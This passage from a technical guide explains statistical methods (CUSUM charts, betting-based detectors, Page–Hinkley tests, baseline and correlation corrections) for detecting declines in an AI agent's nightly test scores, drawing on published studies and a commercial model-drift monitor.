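A CUSUM that adds the same amount for every failure and subtracts the same amount for every pass assumes that all tasks have the same failure rate. If 15 hard tasks always run last, each session ends with a burst of failures that raises the total even though the agent hasn't changed. Shuffling the tasks removes the regular burst. Alternatively, each task can have its own amounts, calculated from its usual failure rate and the rate expected after a decline. A failure on a task the agent almost always passes then adds more to the total than a failure on one it often fails. Zhou and colleagues weighted each of an agent's stored answers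 in this way and detected outdated ones in 1.3 to 5.9 times fewer uses than with the best single weighting they tried.

Tasks that tend to fail together make false alarms more frequent. For a process with a 1% failure rate, Mousavi and Reynolds calculated that one Bernoulli chart raised a false alarm about every 29,200 items when outcomes were independent, but about every 12,700 when each outcome had a correlation of 0.1 with the next. A search service that fails for ten minutes could cause a cluster of failures in an agent's runs. A chart that plots one score per night would be less sensitive to the order of the failures within that night.

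### Detectors based on betting

The thresholds so far depend on a model of the scores, whether normal, binomial or resampled from past sessions. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) introduces a method whose threshold works for any scores with known upper and lower limits. The method treats monitoring as a series of bets.

Imagine that a new gambler with one unit of money arrives every night and bets that the agent's failure rate will exceed 20%. Let xₜ be the share of tasks the agent fails in session t. Each gambler's money is multiplied by

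Lₜ = 1 + λ(xₜ/0.20 − 1),

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the money staked. If the expected failure rate is 20% or less, the expected value of Lₜ is at most 1, and no gambler can expect a profit. The money of all the gamblers together follows the rule

Mₜ = Lₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1), starting from M₀ = 0.

The detector raises an alarm when M reaches a chosen number, for example 938. This guarantees an ARL0 of at least 938 sessions. Each gambler brings one unit of money and expects no profit, so the average amount of money at the alarm can't exceed the average number of gamblers who have arrived, which is the average run length. The money at the alarm is at least 938, so the average run length must be at least 938 sessions.

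With λ = 1, the nightly agent's rule is to add one to the total, M, and then multiply the result by a tenth of the number of failures. In the invented fourteen-night record, M is 5.0 after session 5, when the decline begins, and 91 after session 14, when the ordinary CUSUM chart raises its alarm. At the same failure rate, M would take about ten more nights to reach 938.

The guarantee requires that, while nothing has changed, the expected failure rate is at most 20% every night, given everything that happened on earlier nights. The scores need not be independent or identically distributed. But if one bad night makes another more likely, the expected rate after a bad night may be 23% even though the long-run average is 20%. The team would then have to use 0.23 instead of 0.20, which slows detection.

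The condition also affects how a team can bet on individual tasks. On a fixed test set, an agent that has not declined may still fail a hard task 55% of the time, so a limit of 20% does not hold for every task. The team can avoid this problem by betting on the whole session's failure rate. If the team instead draws every task at random from a large pool, it can bet on each result. The Bernoulli CUSUM is then one of these detectors, with a guaranteed threshold.

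Shin and colleagues warn that this guaranteed threshold may be much higher than necessary for CUSUM-style detectors, which track only the richest gambler instead of adding up everyone's money. In the Bernoulli example, the guarantee for 46,900 tasks requires a threshold of ln(46,900) ≈ 10.8, compared with about 6 from calibration. The higher threshold increases the average delay in detecting a 6-point fall from ten nights to about 19. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the sum of all the gamblers' money when the team has no good model of the unchanged scores.

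In their example, they monitored the Cleveland Cavaliers' points margin over eight basketball seasons, with a guaranteed average of at least 1,000 games between false alarms. The detector that adds up the money signalled an improvement in March 2015, during the season LeBron James returned to the team. The CUSUM-style detector did not signal it until February 2016.

Even the summed version is slower than an ordinary CUSUM chart whose assumptions hold. The ordinary chart takes ten nights to detect a 5.7-point fall. By a rough calculation with λ = 1, the summed version takes about 25 nights if it has just started and about 15 if it has been running for several months.

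Part of this extra delay is unavoidable. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) proves a counterpart to Lorden's limit for detectors that must work with any scores between 0 and 1. As ARL0 grows, the delay cannot fall much below ln(ARL0)/KLinf, where KLinf is the average log-likelihood ratio per session between the declined scores and the permitted distribution most similar to them. For the 5.7-point fall, KLinf is about 0.22, so the formula gives 31 nights, compared with 13.7 for normal scores. Both formulas overstate the delay at this ARL0, but comparing them suggests that the weaker assumptions slightly more than double it. The same paper constructs a detector whose delay approaches the limit as false alarms become very rare.

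The guarantee also assumes that the team knows the unchanged average. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) replace it with the average of observations collected before monitoring starts. The guarantee then holds only in the limit as the number of those observations grows, although 30 were enough to control false alarms effectively in their experiments. Their version also assumes independent observations, which makes it less general than the original method. A betting detector may be worth the extra week or two for a team that cannot justify any model of its scores, but a team with a year of stable sessions has little reason to choose one over a calibrated CUSUM chart.

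### A test on 100-turn dialogues

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, by Ali Şenol, contains the most direct test of CUSUM charts on a language model's declining accuracy. The detectors performed poorly because some records were too short and because some metrics did not fall when accuracy fell.

Şenol built 100-turn dialogues in which a model had to track something that changed, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Every turn ended in a question with one exact answer. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 dialogues twice, once with the full conversation history and once with only a verified summary of the current state. The difficulty stayed constant in 12 of the dialogues and changed at fixed turns in the other 18, with the first change at turn 34 or 51.

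The study applied five detectors, including CUSUM and EWMA, to accuracy and five other measures of quality. Each detector used an average over a window, normally the last 20 turns. Şenol set each detector's threshold so that no more than 5% of the constant-difficulty dialogues would trigger an alarm. An alarm counted as a detection only if it came within 33 turns of the change.

This calibration failed with the full history. The early drop in accuracy, from about 0.6 to about 0.1, also affected the constant-difficulty dialogues, which should have represented normal behaviour. For accuracy, most configurations had no threshold that met the 5% limit. On the other measures, the detectors found at most 11% of the scheduled changes.

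The dialogues with the verified summary avoided this drop, so they were a fairer test. Şenol developed the detection rules on GPT-4o-mini, then applied them unchanged to the other two models. The CUSUM chart of accuracy detected the change in 6 of 18 dialogues for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma.

The monitor's design explains some of these misses. It needed a full window of 20 turns and then skipped the first 20 window averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, six turns after the earliest change. In a later check, Şenol removed the window and ran a CUSUM chart on the individual turns, using turns 1 to 30 as the baseline. This version detected changes in accuracy in 13 of 18 dialogues for GPT-4o-mini, 14 for Llama and 15 for Gemma. However, its threshold came from GPT-4o-mini and did not transfer well. Among the 12 dialogues of constant difficulty for each model, it raised alarms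 in none of GPT-4o-mini's and 3 of Llama's. Because Şenol designed this version after seeing the first results, it is weaker evidence than the frozen test.

#### Too few outcomes

A 100-turn dialogue yields 100 right or wrong answers, as many as two nights of the 50-task test. The scheduled changes lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 points, and the detectors had only 33 turns to detect them. After a drop from 0.80 to 0.70, a Bernoulli CUSUM tuned to that drop gains only about 0.028 per turn on average. Over 33 turns the gain is 0.93, so the answers are about 2.5 times as likely under the decline as under no change, which is too little evidence for a reliable alarm at any threshold.

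Şenol derives a formula for the smallest drop that a window average can reveal. Suppose the window contains n independent answers, with accuracy p₀ before the change and p₁ after it. The average then has a standard deviation of σ₀/√n before and σ₁/√n after, where σ² = p(1 − p). To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%, the alarm limit must lie 1.645 × σ₀/√n below p₀. To detect the drop with a probability of 80%, the new accuracy must lie a further 0.842 × σ₁/√n below the limit. The drop must therefore be at least

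(1.645 × σ₀ + 0.842 × σ₁)/√n.

With an accuracy of 0.80 and a 20-turn window, the bound is 0.24 for one dialogue. Pooling answers from several dialogues at the same turn increases n and lowers the bound to 0.10 for six dialogues and 0.05 for 18. The formula assumes the data are checked only once. Checking at every turn from 34 to 100 means dividing the 5% error probability among 67 checks, which raises the three bounds to 0.38, 0.15 and 0.09.

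The same formula gives 15 points for a single session of the nightly agent, but it applies only to a limit on an average. A CUSUM chart can keep adding evidence for as long as the decline lasts, and a nightly test has no fixed end, unlike Şenol's dialogues, which ended at turn 100.

Simulations with the study's own detectors gave similar results. With a single dialogue, the detectors caught a drop in accuracy 80% of the time only when it was about 50 points. With six pooled dialogues, a 20-point drop was enough, and with 18, a 10-point drop.

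Pooling also worked on the real dialogues. When Şenol combined the six from each scenario, a CUSUM chart of accuracy detected all three kinds of scheduled change in both Llama and Gemma. But this left only two records of constant difficulty per model, and one of Gemma's triggered a false alarm. Neither of Llama's did, but with only two records, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 such records without an alarm, or 354 dialogues.

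A team could pool results from several copies of an agent, or from several customers' test sets, in the same way. This helps only if the decline affects most of them. If one copy's score out of six falls by 6 points, the pooled score falls by 1 point while sigma shrinks by a factor of about 2.4, so the fall is harder to see in the pooled score than in that copy's own score.

#### Metrics that did not follow accuracy

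More data would not have fixed the other measures. With the full history, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last twenty. Over the same period, the similarity between repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Logical coherence, which measures whether neighbouring steps of the reasoning contradict each other, fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. Agreement among the final answers dropped from 0.79 to 0.64, but mostly after accuracy had already fallen, and it rose for a while as accuracy halved. Şenol suggests that a model that has adopted a wrong figure can keep reasoning from it consistently.

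Similarity rose here, so a chart that looks for a fall would never have raised an alarm, and a longer record would only have made the estimate of the rise more precise. Coherence did no better when the verified summary removed the early collapse. In the frozen test, a simple limit on coherence flagged 11 of Llama's 18 dialogues with a change, but also 6 of the 12 without one. For Gemma, it flagged 16 of the 18 and 3 of the 12. In the later CUSUM check, coherence detected the change in only 5 to 8 of the 18 dialogues per model, and for Llama and Gemma its alarms usually came later than those from accuracy.

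A team that cannot grade its agent's answers may chart a substitute, such as consistency or cost per task. Before relying on it, the team should make the agent worse on purpose, for instance by removing a tool, and check that the substitute moves in the expected direction.

The study is a limited guide to nightly testing. Its models are far weaker than those of late 2026, partly because even the hardest questions were too easy for the calibration when a newer model answered them. Turns within a dialogue also differ from repeated sessions because a mistake at turn 7 can spoil every later answer. The outcomes are therefore not independent, and positive dependence makes the smallest detectable drop larger than the formula suggests. Both dialogues and nightly sessions need a baseline free of decline. If the agent was already getting worse when the team set the target, the chart has no sound basis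 for judging new scores.

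## Fixed, estimated and moving targets

The nightly example treats its target of 0.80 as known. In practice, most teams estimate the target and sigma from a baseline period, the first stretch of recorded sessions. The target is the average of the baseline scores, and sigma is their standard deviation.

Some teams use a required pass rate as the target instead. The chart then shows whether the agent meets the requirement, not whether it has declined. With a target of 0.80, k = 0.5 and h = 5, an agent that has always averaged 0.78 would trigger an alarm about every 76 nights.

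### Checking that the baseline was stable

A baseline is useful only if the agent did not change while the team was collecting it. The team should first confirm that nobody changed the model, the prompt, the tools or the tests during the baseline sessions. It can then compare the average score in the first half of the sessions with the average in the second half. With 20 sessions, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.45 sigma, or 2.5 points, so a gap of more than 5 points is suspicious.

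This check misses most slow declines. If the agent lost 0.05 sigma a night throughout the baseline, the halves would differ by half a sigma on average, and the check would detect the decline only about one time in five. By the end, the agent would have lost 5.4 points, and the target would be about midway between the agent's old and new levels.

The measured sigma is a second check. On a fixed test set whose tasks pass or fail independently, sigma should not be much above the binomial value of 5.7 points. A much larger value means that something is raising or lowering the scores of whole sessions, possibly a change in the agent during the baseline.

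Deleting a bad night from the baseline is reasonable if the night had a known fault, such as an outage that stopped half the tasks. Deleting a score just because it is low makes the target too high and sigma too small, and both errors cause false alarms. Removing only the lowest of 20 ordinary scores cuts ARL0 from about 938 sessions to about 220 when these errors are of average size.

### How estimation error changes the false-alarm rate

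Even a stable baseline gives an imprecise target. The average of m sessions has a standard error of sigma/√m, which is 0.22 sigma for 20 sessions, or about 1.3 points for the nightly agent. A target that is 0.22 sigma too high adds that amount to every shortfall, which has the same effect as lowering k from 0.5 to 0.28. Siegmund's formula then gives an ARL0 of 169 sessions instead of 938. A target that is too low by the same amount raises ARL0 to about 7,200.

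The table repeats the calculation for other baselines. The last column shows the average delay in detecting a 5.7-point fall when the target is one standard error too low. With the correct target, the delay is ten nights.

| Baseline sessions | Standard error (sigma) | ARL0, target too high | ARL0, target too low | Delay, target too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 94 | 17,600 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 169 | 7,200 | 16 |
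| 50 | 0.14 | 303 | 3,300 | 13 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 415 | 2,260 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 720 | 1,230 | 11 |

About one baseline estimate in three is off by more than one standard error. If the target is too low, the chart rarely gives a false alarm, but it is slow to detect small declines. With 20 baseline sessions and a target one standard error too low, the average delay in detecting a 3-point fall grows from 34 nights to about 100.

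Errors in sigma matter almost as much. An estimate of sigma from twenty sessions is accurate to within about 16%. If the estimate is 16% too small, K and H are also too small, and ARL0 drops to about 240. If it is 16% too large, ARL0 rises to about 4,900.

Jones, Champ and Rigdon (2001), in *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated*, warned that estimating parameters can substantially increase false alarms and also make a chart less sensitive to real changes. They studied EWMA charts, but the table shows how the two effects can occur together in CUSUM charts. Some teams set the target too high and investigate a decline that didn't happen, while others set it too low and miss a real one. *The Run Length Distribution of the CUSUM Chart with Estimated Parameters* (2004), by the same researchers, gives a method for approximating the full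 distribution of run lengths for CUSUM charts.

A team has only one baseline, so an ARL0 averaged over all possible baselines is of limited use to it. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, point out that users usually run a chart on the same estimates for some time, even after it signals, and sometimes use those estimates for several charts. They therefore recommend looking at the ARL0 conditional on a chart's own estimates. With 20 baseline sessions, errors in the target alone give about 35% of charts an ARL0 less than half the intended value. The average over all baselines does not show this because the charts with very long run lengths raise it.

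### Longer baselines and safer thresholds

The simplest remedy is a longer baseline. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 baseline samples for a firm guarantee on false alarms. It simulated a CUSUM chart for short production runs, with a target average of 30 inspections before a false alarm. With 25 baseline samples, users should expect the actual average to fall between about 24 and 31. The runs ended after 30 inspections, so the average could not go much higher. A nightly chart has no such limit, so its range could be wider.

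Collecting 100 scores at one session a night takes more than three months. Five sessions a night would take 20 nights, but scores from the same night may be more alike than scores from different nights. AI Stupid Level, a website that repeatedly tests about two dozen models, found this pattern in scores from 49 models. Its *Measuring change. Informing decisions* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 2.8 points within a day and 8.4 points between daily medians. The site cautions that changes to its tests and models may explain part of the gap. If nightly scores varied this way, a sigma measured within one day would be a third of the correct value, and the chart would give a false alarm about every 11 nights.

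Raising the threshold is the other remedy. Gandy and Kvaløy calculate how much to raise it with the bootstrap, which resamples past scores like the simulation described earlier but also redraws the baseline each time. For the nightly chart, a simplified version works like this:

1. Treat the baseline scores as the agent's true distribution of scores.
2. Draw an equally long baseline from them at random, with replacement, and estimate a target and sigma from it.
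3. Find the threshold that a chart with these estimates would need to reach the desired ARL0 on scores from the original collection.
4. Repeat this many times and use a threshold that would have been high enough in, say, 90% of the repetitions.

A short baseline leaves the team with either more false alarms or slower detection. For normal scores, Siegmund's formula implies that after 20 baseline sessions the team would have to raise h from 5 to about 9.4 to be 90% sure of an ARL0 of at least 938, counting only the error in the target. If the target was in fact correct, detecting a 5.7-point fall would then take 19 nights on average instead of ten. After 100 baseline sessions, h = 6.3 is enough and the average delay is 13 nights.

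*Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (Chatterjee and Qiu, 2009) describes a chart for scores that are not normally distributed. Its threshold depends on the number of sessions since the total was last zero, up to a maximum number, and is constant after that. Chatterjee and Qiu estimate these thresholds from data recorded before any change, so a poor baseline still produces poor thresholds.

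Resampling a baseline can also understate the uncertainty. Wu and Apley (2026), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, studied a chart that detects when a machine-learning model no longer fits new data. They used two nested rounds of resampling, the outer for chance variation in the original data and the inner for variation in future data. The standard version of this procedure substantially underestimated the variability of the chart's statistic, so they added a correction. Their chart is a form of EWMA, so the correction does not transfer directly to a CUSUM chart. A team that writes its own bootstrap should still test it on simulated scores before using it.

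### Self-starting charts

A self-starting CUSUM chart needs no separate baseline period. It compares each score with the average and standard deviation of all earlier scores, then updates both to include the new score. Douglas Hawkins described this kind of chart in 1987.

Let x̄ₜ₋₁ and sₜ₋₁ be the average and standard deviation of the scores before session t. The chart calculates

Tₜ = √((t − 1)/t) × (x̄ₜ₋₁ − xₜ)/sₜ₋₁.

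While the agent is unchanged and its scores are normal, Tₜ follows Student's t distribution with t − 2 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution because a standard deviation estimated from only a few scores is unreliable. The chart replaces Tₜ with the standard normal value with the same tail probability and uses that value in an ordinary CUSUM. These values are independent and exactly standard normal, so ARL0 is the same as if the team had known the target and sigma.

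In the invented fourteen-night record, the first five sessions average 40 passes, with a standard deviation of 1.58. Session 6 has 36 passes, which is 2.53 standard deviations below that average. The square-root factor reduces this to 2.31, and the conversion from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom reduces it to 1.74. The chart then subtracts k = 0.5 and adds the remaining 1.24 to its total.

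Over the next eight nights, each low score lowers the average used for later comparisons. The average falls from 40 passes before session 6 to 38.2 before session 14, and the standard deviation grows from 1.6 to 2.4. After session 14, when the ordinary chart raises its alarm, the self-starting total is only about half the threshold of 5. A decline that begins early in the record can therefore become part of the baseline before the self-starting chart raises an alarm. This risk is smaller when the decline starts later. After 100 ordinary sessions, ten nights at a lower level move the average only 9% of the way towards that level.

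*Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs* (2017) describes another self-starting chart, which ranks the size of each deviation among all deviations so far and keeps its sign. The chart needs no estimate of sigma, and it detects small declines almost as quickly as a normal CUSUM when ARL0 is large. However, the user still has to supply the centre from which deviations are measured, so any error in that target remains. The chart also assumes that scores are symmetrical around the centre, which is only roughly true of an agent that passes 80% of its tasks.

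### How a rolling target absorbs a decline

Many monitoring systems use a rolling target, which is the average score of only the latest sessions. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) describes the sliding window as the most popular way to choose data for drift detection, but notes that few researchers have studied this choice. A rolling target is convenient because nobody has to maintain it, but if scores decline and stay low, the window eventually contains only the lower scores.

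Suppose the nightly agent's target is its average pass rate over the previous 20 sessions, and its pass rate drops from 80.0% to 74.3% and stays there. The table leaves out noise and gives all values in points, with K set to 2.8 and the alarm threshold to 28.3.

| Night of the decline | Rolling target | Shortfall | Shortfall − K | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 78.9 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 11.3 |
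| 10 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 15.6 |
| 11 | 77.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 15.6 |
| 15 | 76.0 | 1.7 | −1.1 | 12.7 |
| 20 | 74.6 | 0.3 | −2.5 | 2.8 |
| 21 | 74.3 | 0.0 | −2.8 | 0 |

On the first night, all 20 sessions in the window predate the decline, so the chart shows the full shortfall. Each later night, a lower score replaces an old one in the window, and the target drops by 0.28 points. After ten nights, half the scores in the window are low, so the shortfall equals K and the total stops growing, at little more than half the threshold. After 20 nights, the target equals the agent's new level, and the agent appears normal although nobody has fixed it. With a fixed target, the total would have passed the threshold on the eleventh night.

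For a sudden fall of d sigma and a window of w sessions, the total peaks at roughly

w × (d − k)² / (2d)

in units of sigma. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the window must cover nearly 40 sessions before a one-sigma fall can trigger an alarm without help from noise. For a 3-point fall, even a chart designed for it, with k = 0.27 and h = 8.1, needs a window of about 127 sessions.

Gradual decline is even harder to detect with a rolling target. If the agent loses 0.025 sigma a night, the 20-session average lags by 10.5 nights of decline, so the shortfall levels off at 0.26 sigma. This is below k = 0.5, so the total has no upward trend however far the agent falls. Against a fixed target, the shortfall passes k after 20 nights and keeps growing.

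AgentStatus, a company that monitors agents, compares each agent's current results with its average over the past seven days. The company reports that this method recorded 1,540,508 drift events in 30 days, although one long regression can account for hundreds of them. If an agent drops to a lower level and stays there, the events should stop after about a week, when the average covers only the lower results. A team watching the number of events could mistake their absence for a recovery.

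### Agents that are supposed to change

A fixed target is a problem when an agent is meant to learn. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared fixed and rolling limits on a simulated group of five language-model agents. The agents asked one another questions from a set of 50, and the right answers to ten changed over time. Agents that kept their first answers soon fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten, no better than chance. Agents that favoured recent information did much better, so continual change in their behaviour was a sign that they were working properly.

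Helm and colleagues summarised the behaviour of the whole group of agents in one number per step and plotted it on Shewhart charts. When they fixed the limits using steps 100 to 300, the number drifted outside them and set off repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning. When they based the limits on the latest 200 steps, the number stayed mostly within them.

They also proved that rolling limits can miss a lasting shift. If the window holds w observations, then w steps after the shift all of them come from the shifted data, and the chance of an alarm is the same as if nothing had happened. Helm and colleagues argue that this extends to CUSUM charts, but they did not test it in an experiment. When a CUSUM chart has a rolling target, its total keeps whatever it gained while the shifted data were entering the window, but gains nothing on average after that, as in the table above.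 Deliberate change can also escape rolling limits if it is slow enough.

The proof assumes that observations are independent and follow one distribution until a change occurs, and Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation violates this assumption. They conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate change and catch all harmful change.

Choosing a target is easier for a chart of pass rates than in their simulation. The number they tracked responded to any change in behaviour, whereas a downward chart of pass rates does not raise an alarm when learning raises the score. A fixed target is therefore the better default for the nightly test, with planned reviews to keep it up to date as the agent improves. The choice is harder for measurements such as answer length or the number of tool calls, which a healthy agent may change in either direction.

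### The Page–Hinkley test

The Page–Hinkley test falls between a fixed target and a rolling one. It is a CUSUM whose target is the running mean, the average of all scores since the test last started. The name combines E. S. Page with David Hinkley, whose 1971 paper on cumulative sums appears in the bibliography of Menelaus, a software library for detecting drift. For declines, the test updates

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + (meanₜ − xₜ − δ)

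and raises an alarm when mₜ exceeds its lowest value so far by more than λ. Subtracting the lowest value does the same job as the floor at zero. The tolerance δ corresponds to K and the threshold λ to H.

The running mean includes every score since the start, so it adjusts to a decline more slowly than a short window does, and this lag increases as the record grows. After n normal sessions and j sessions at a level d lower, the expected shortfall from the running mean is d × n/(n + j). In the tenth session after a 5.7-point fall, the shortfall is still 5.2 points if 100 normal sessions came before the fall, but only 2.8 if ten did.

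The running mean reduces but does not remove the need for a baseline period. After three sessions, the mean is too uncertain to be a reliable comparison for the fourth. The test therefore needs a minimum number of sessions before it can raise an alarm.

### A live monitor of commercial models

AI Stupid Level applies this test to models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It tests each model's coding every four hours and its reasoning and tool use once a day. Each type of test has its own detector, which uses one median score per day. According to AI Stupid Level's *How we test AI models and detect drift*, δ is 0.01, or one point on a 100-point scale. The threshold λ is 0.30 for coding and reasoning. For tool use it is 0.50, and the total must stay above it for three days in a row. A detector needs ten daily results before it can raise an alarm.

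The site measured its error rates by simulation. It added a drop of known size to scores that otherwise varied around a constant level. It repeated this 400 times for each combination of noise and drop, and counted a detection if the alarm came within 30 days. It also ran the detector on scores with no drop. The table shows the results for the 0.30 threshold. The last column gives Siegmund's approximation for an ordinary CUSUM chart with a fixed target and the same K and H.

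| Daily standard deviation (points) | 3-point drop: detected, median delay | 5-point drop: detected, median delay | False alarms, simulated | False alarms, fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 91%, 18 days | 100%, 8 days | none in 44,000 days | practically none |
| 3 | 88%, 15 days | 100%, 7 days | 1 per 4,400 days | 1 per 7,700 days |
| 5 | 84%, 11 days | 98%, 5 days | 1 per 180 days | 1 per 170 days |

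The detector seems to react faster to noisier models only because δ and λ are fixed in points. When the daily standard deviation rises from 1.5 to 5 points, k drops from 0.67 to 0.2 and h from 20 to 6. At the highest noise level, about 15% of unchanged models would trigger an alarm within 30 days, so some of the detections in that row were probably caused by noise rather than by a regression.

Tool use has a stricter rule because of this sensitivity to noise. The typical model's daily standard deviation was 3.9 points on tool use in mid-September 2026, compared with 2.0 on reasoning. The site estimates that the 0.30 threshold would produce about two false alarms a month on tool use across all its models, and that the stricter rule produces one every three to four months. But the stricter rule detects a lasting 3-point drop within 30 days less than half the time.

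Ten days of history is enough to detect a large drop but not a small one. Suppose a model's score drops by 3 points just after its detector becomes active. Without noise, the total peaks at about 0.12 and then shrinks, because the running mean moves toward the new scores before the total gets near the threshold of 0.30. To reach the threshold, the total needs about 24 normal days before a 3-point drop, or about 80 before a 2-point drop. The delays in the site's simulation are close to those for a fixed target, so they probably describe detectors with a long history better than new ones.

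AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* explains that the site chose the tolerance and threshold by trying different values on its past scores, so that ordinary fluctuation would not cause alarms. If those scores included a real decline that nobody had noticed, the site may have chosen a threshold too high to detect it. The simulations are a useful separate check because the site knew exactly when each drop began, but they leave out some features of real scores, such as runs of bad days.

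The monitor's errors are hard to measure on real models. In 1,332 model-days, an earlier version raised seven alarms that the site could not link to any known change, or about one per 190 model-days. The site declined to call this a false-alarm rate, because an alarm without a known cause may still be correct. It could not estimate how many declines the monitor missed, because the period contained no confirmed decline. In September 2026, the site withdrew 492 incidents that older rules had raised without a significance test.

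On 8 November 2026, all 75 current detectors, three for each of 25 models, were active and none had raised an alarm. According to AI Stupid Level, they had been active since early October, or roughly 2,600 detector-days. If the detectors are independent, the absence of alarms over this short period is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as about one per 900 detector-days. There may also have been small declines that the detectors had too little history to catch.

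All these figures come from AI Stupid Level itself. The site has a commercial interest in the detectors because it sells subscriptions and a routing service that chooses a model for each customer request and gives lower priority to models with an open alarm. It says no model provider funds it. Others can repeat the simulations because the site publishes the formula and constants, but they cannot fully check the scores because the test tasks are private.

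## Correlated sessions, changing judges and changing tests

The calculations so far assume that session scores are independent and that they fall only when the agent gets worse. Real scores often break both assumptions. A few bad nights in a row can trigger an alarm even when there is no lasting change. The judge (the person or language model that grades the agent's answers) can also become stricter, which lowers every score at once.

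### Why neighbouring sessions have similar scores

An agent that keeps its memory between sessions can store a wrong fact one night and rely on it the next. A temporary fault outside the agent can also last several nights. Suppose a broken search service makes the nightly agent fail five extra tasks a night for three nights. After the allowance of 1.4 tasks a night, the total rises by nearly 11 tasks, more than three quarters of the way to the threshold. Scores from live use are also correlated because, as Xie notes, users adapt to a system's earlier responses.

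Load on the provider's servers is another possible cause. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) had a fixed version of GPT-4o solve the same physics task ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The scores showed no long-term drift, but daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-run averages. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may reduce quality to save computing power when demand is high, but they did not measure load and tested only one task on one model.

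A cycle distorts the chart less than a lasting fault does, because good nights soon follow the bad ones. The weekly cycle had an amplitude of about 1.6 points. On the nightly chart, the worse half of the week would add at most about 3.6 points to the total, compared with a threshold of 28.3.

### The effect on false alarms

Let r be the correlation between the scores of neighbouring sessions. In the simplest model, a first-order autoregression, the correlation is r² between sessions two nights apart, r³ between sessions three nights apart, and so on. Over a long record, correlation multiplies the variance of the summed scores by

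1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r)/(1 − r).

For r = 0.3 the factor is 1.3/0.7 ≈ 1.86, so the summed shortfalls vary as if sigma were √1.86 ≈ 1.36 times as large. In units of this larger sigma, k drops from 0.5 to 0.37 and h from 5 to 3.67. Siegmund's formula then gives an ARL0 of about 112 sessions instead of 938.

This figure is approximate, and rescaling the formula's overshoot correction as well would give 87. Either way, the chart would raise a false alarm about the nightly agent every three or four months instead of every two and a half years.

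| r | Variance factor | ARL0 with h = 5 | h needed for an ARL0 of 938 | Average nights to detect a 5.7-point fall with that h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 938 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 405 | 6.0 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 112 | 8.7 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 42 | 13 | 25 |

Two papers give more exact calculations. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* derives a formula for a variant of CUSUM called the cumulative score chart. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) adds independent noise to the autoregression and reports that correlation can significantly affect both EWMA and CUSUM charts.

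The added noise makes the model more realistic for an agent, whose results vary by chance every night on top of any lasting disturbance. With this noise, the correlation between neighbouring nights can understate the problem. Suppose a slow disturbance accounts for a third of the variance and loses a tenth of its strength each night. Neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.3, but the variance factor is 7 instead of 1.86. A team should therefore also check the correlation between scores several nights apart.

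A short baseline can't reliably show whether sessions are correlated. The standard error of an estimated correlation is about 1/√m for m sessions. With 20 sessions it is 0.22, so an estimate of 0.3 is barely distinguishable from zero. With 100 sessions it is 0.1.

### Remedies for correlated scores

One remedy is to chart forecast errors. Before each session, the team forecasts the score as target + r × (previous score − target), then charts how far the actual score falls short of the forecast. If the autoregression is correct, these errors are independent while the agent is unchanged, so the usual k and h give the usual ARL0. But the forecast also adapts to a real decline, so when r = 0.3, only 70% of the fall counts as an error from the second night on. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the chart then takes about 18 nights on average to detect a 5.7-point fall.

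*Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* compares ordinary charts with charts designed for correlated data. It concludes that an EWMA chart's ability to detect shifts is quite robust to correlation. This suggests that a team can often keep an ordinary chart if it corrects the alarm limit.

Another option is to put more time between scores. Testing every third night reduces the correlation from 0.3 to 0.03 but discards two thirds of the data. With the threshold set for one false alarm per 938 nights, detecting the same fall takes about 25 nights. Averaging the scores over each week reduces the correlation to about 0.05 without discarding any results, and detection then takes two to three weeks.

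The third remedy keeps the nightly scores and uses block resampling to raise h. Unlike the earlier resampling, this method draws blocks of consecutive scores and joins them into a long artificial record, which keeps most runs of bad nights intact. The team then adjusts h as before. *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (Mathieu, von Sachs and colleagues, 2020) uses block resampling on sunspot counts from many observatories.

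Each join between blocks still breaks the correlation. For r = 0.3, blocks of seven nights give a variance factor of 1.68 instead of 1.86, so the threshold is slightly too low. Longer blocks reduce this error but need a longer baseline.

Charting forecast errors, charting weekly averages and raising the threshold all lead to similar delays, because correlated scores contain less information than independent ones. With r = 0.3, 100 sessions give about as precise an estimate of the agent's average as 54 independent sessions would. Block resampling is the best default for a team with several months of stable scores, because it works without a correct model of the correlation. If the team can remove the cause of the correlation, for instance by clearing the agent's memory between sessions, it avoids the extra delay.

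### Judges that change

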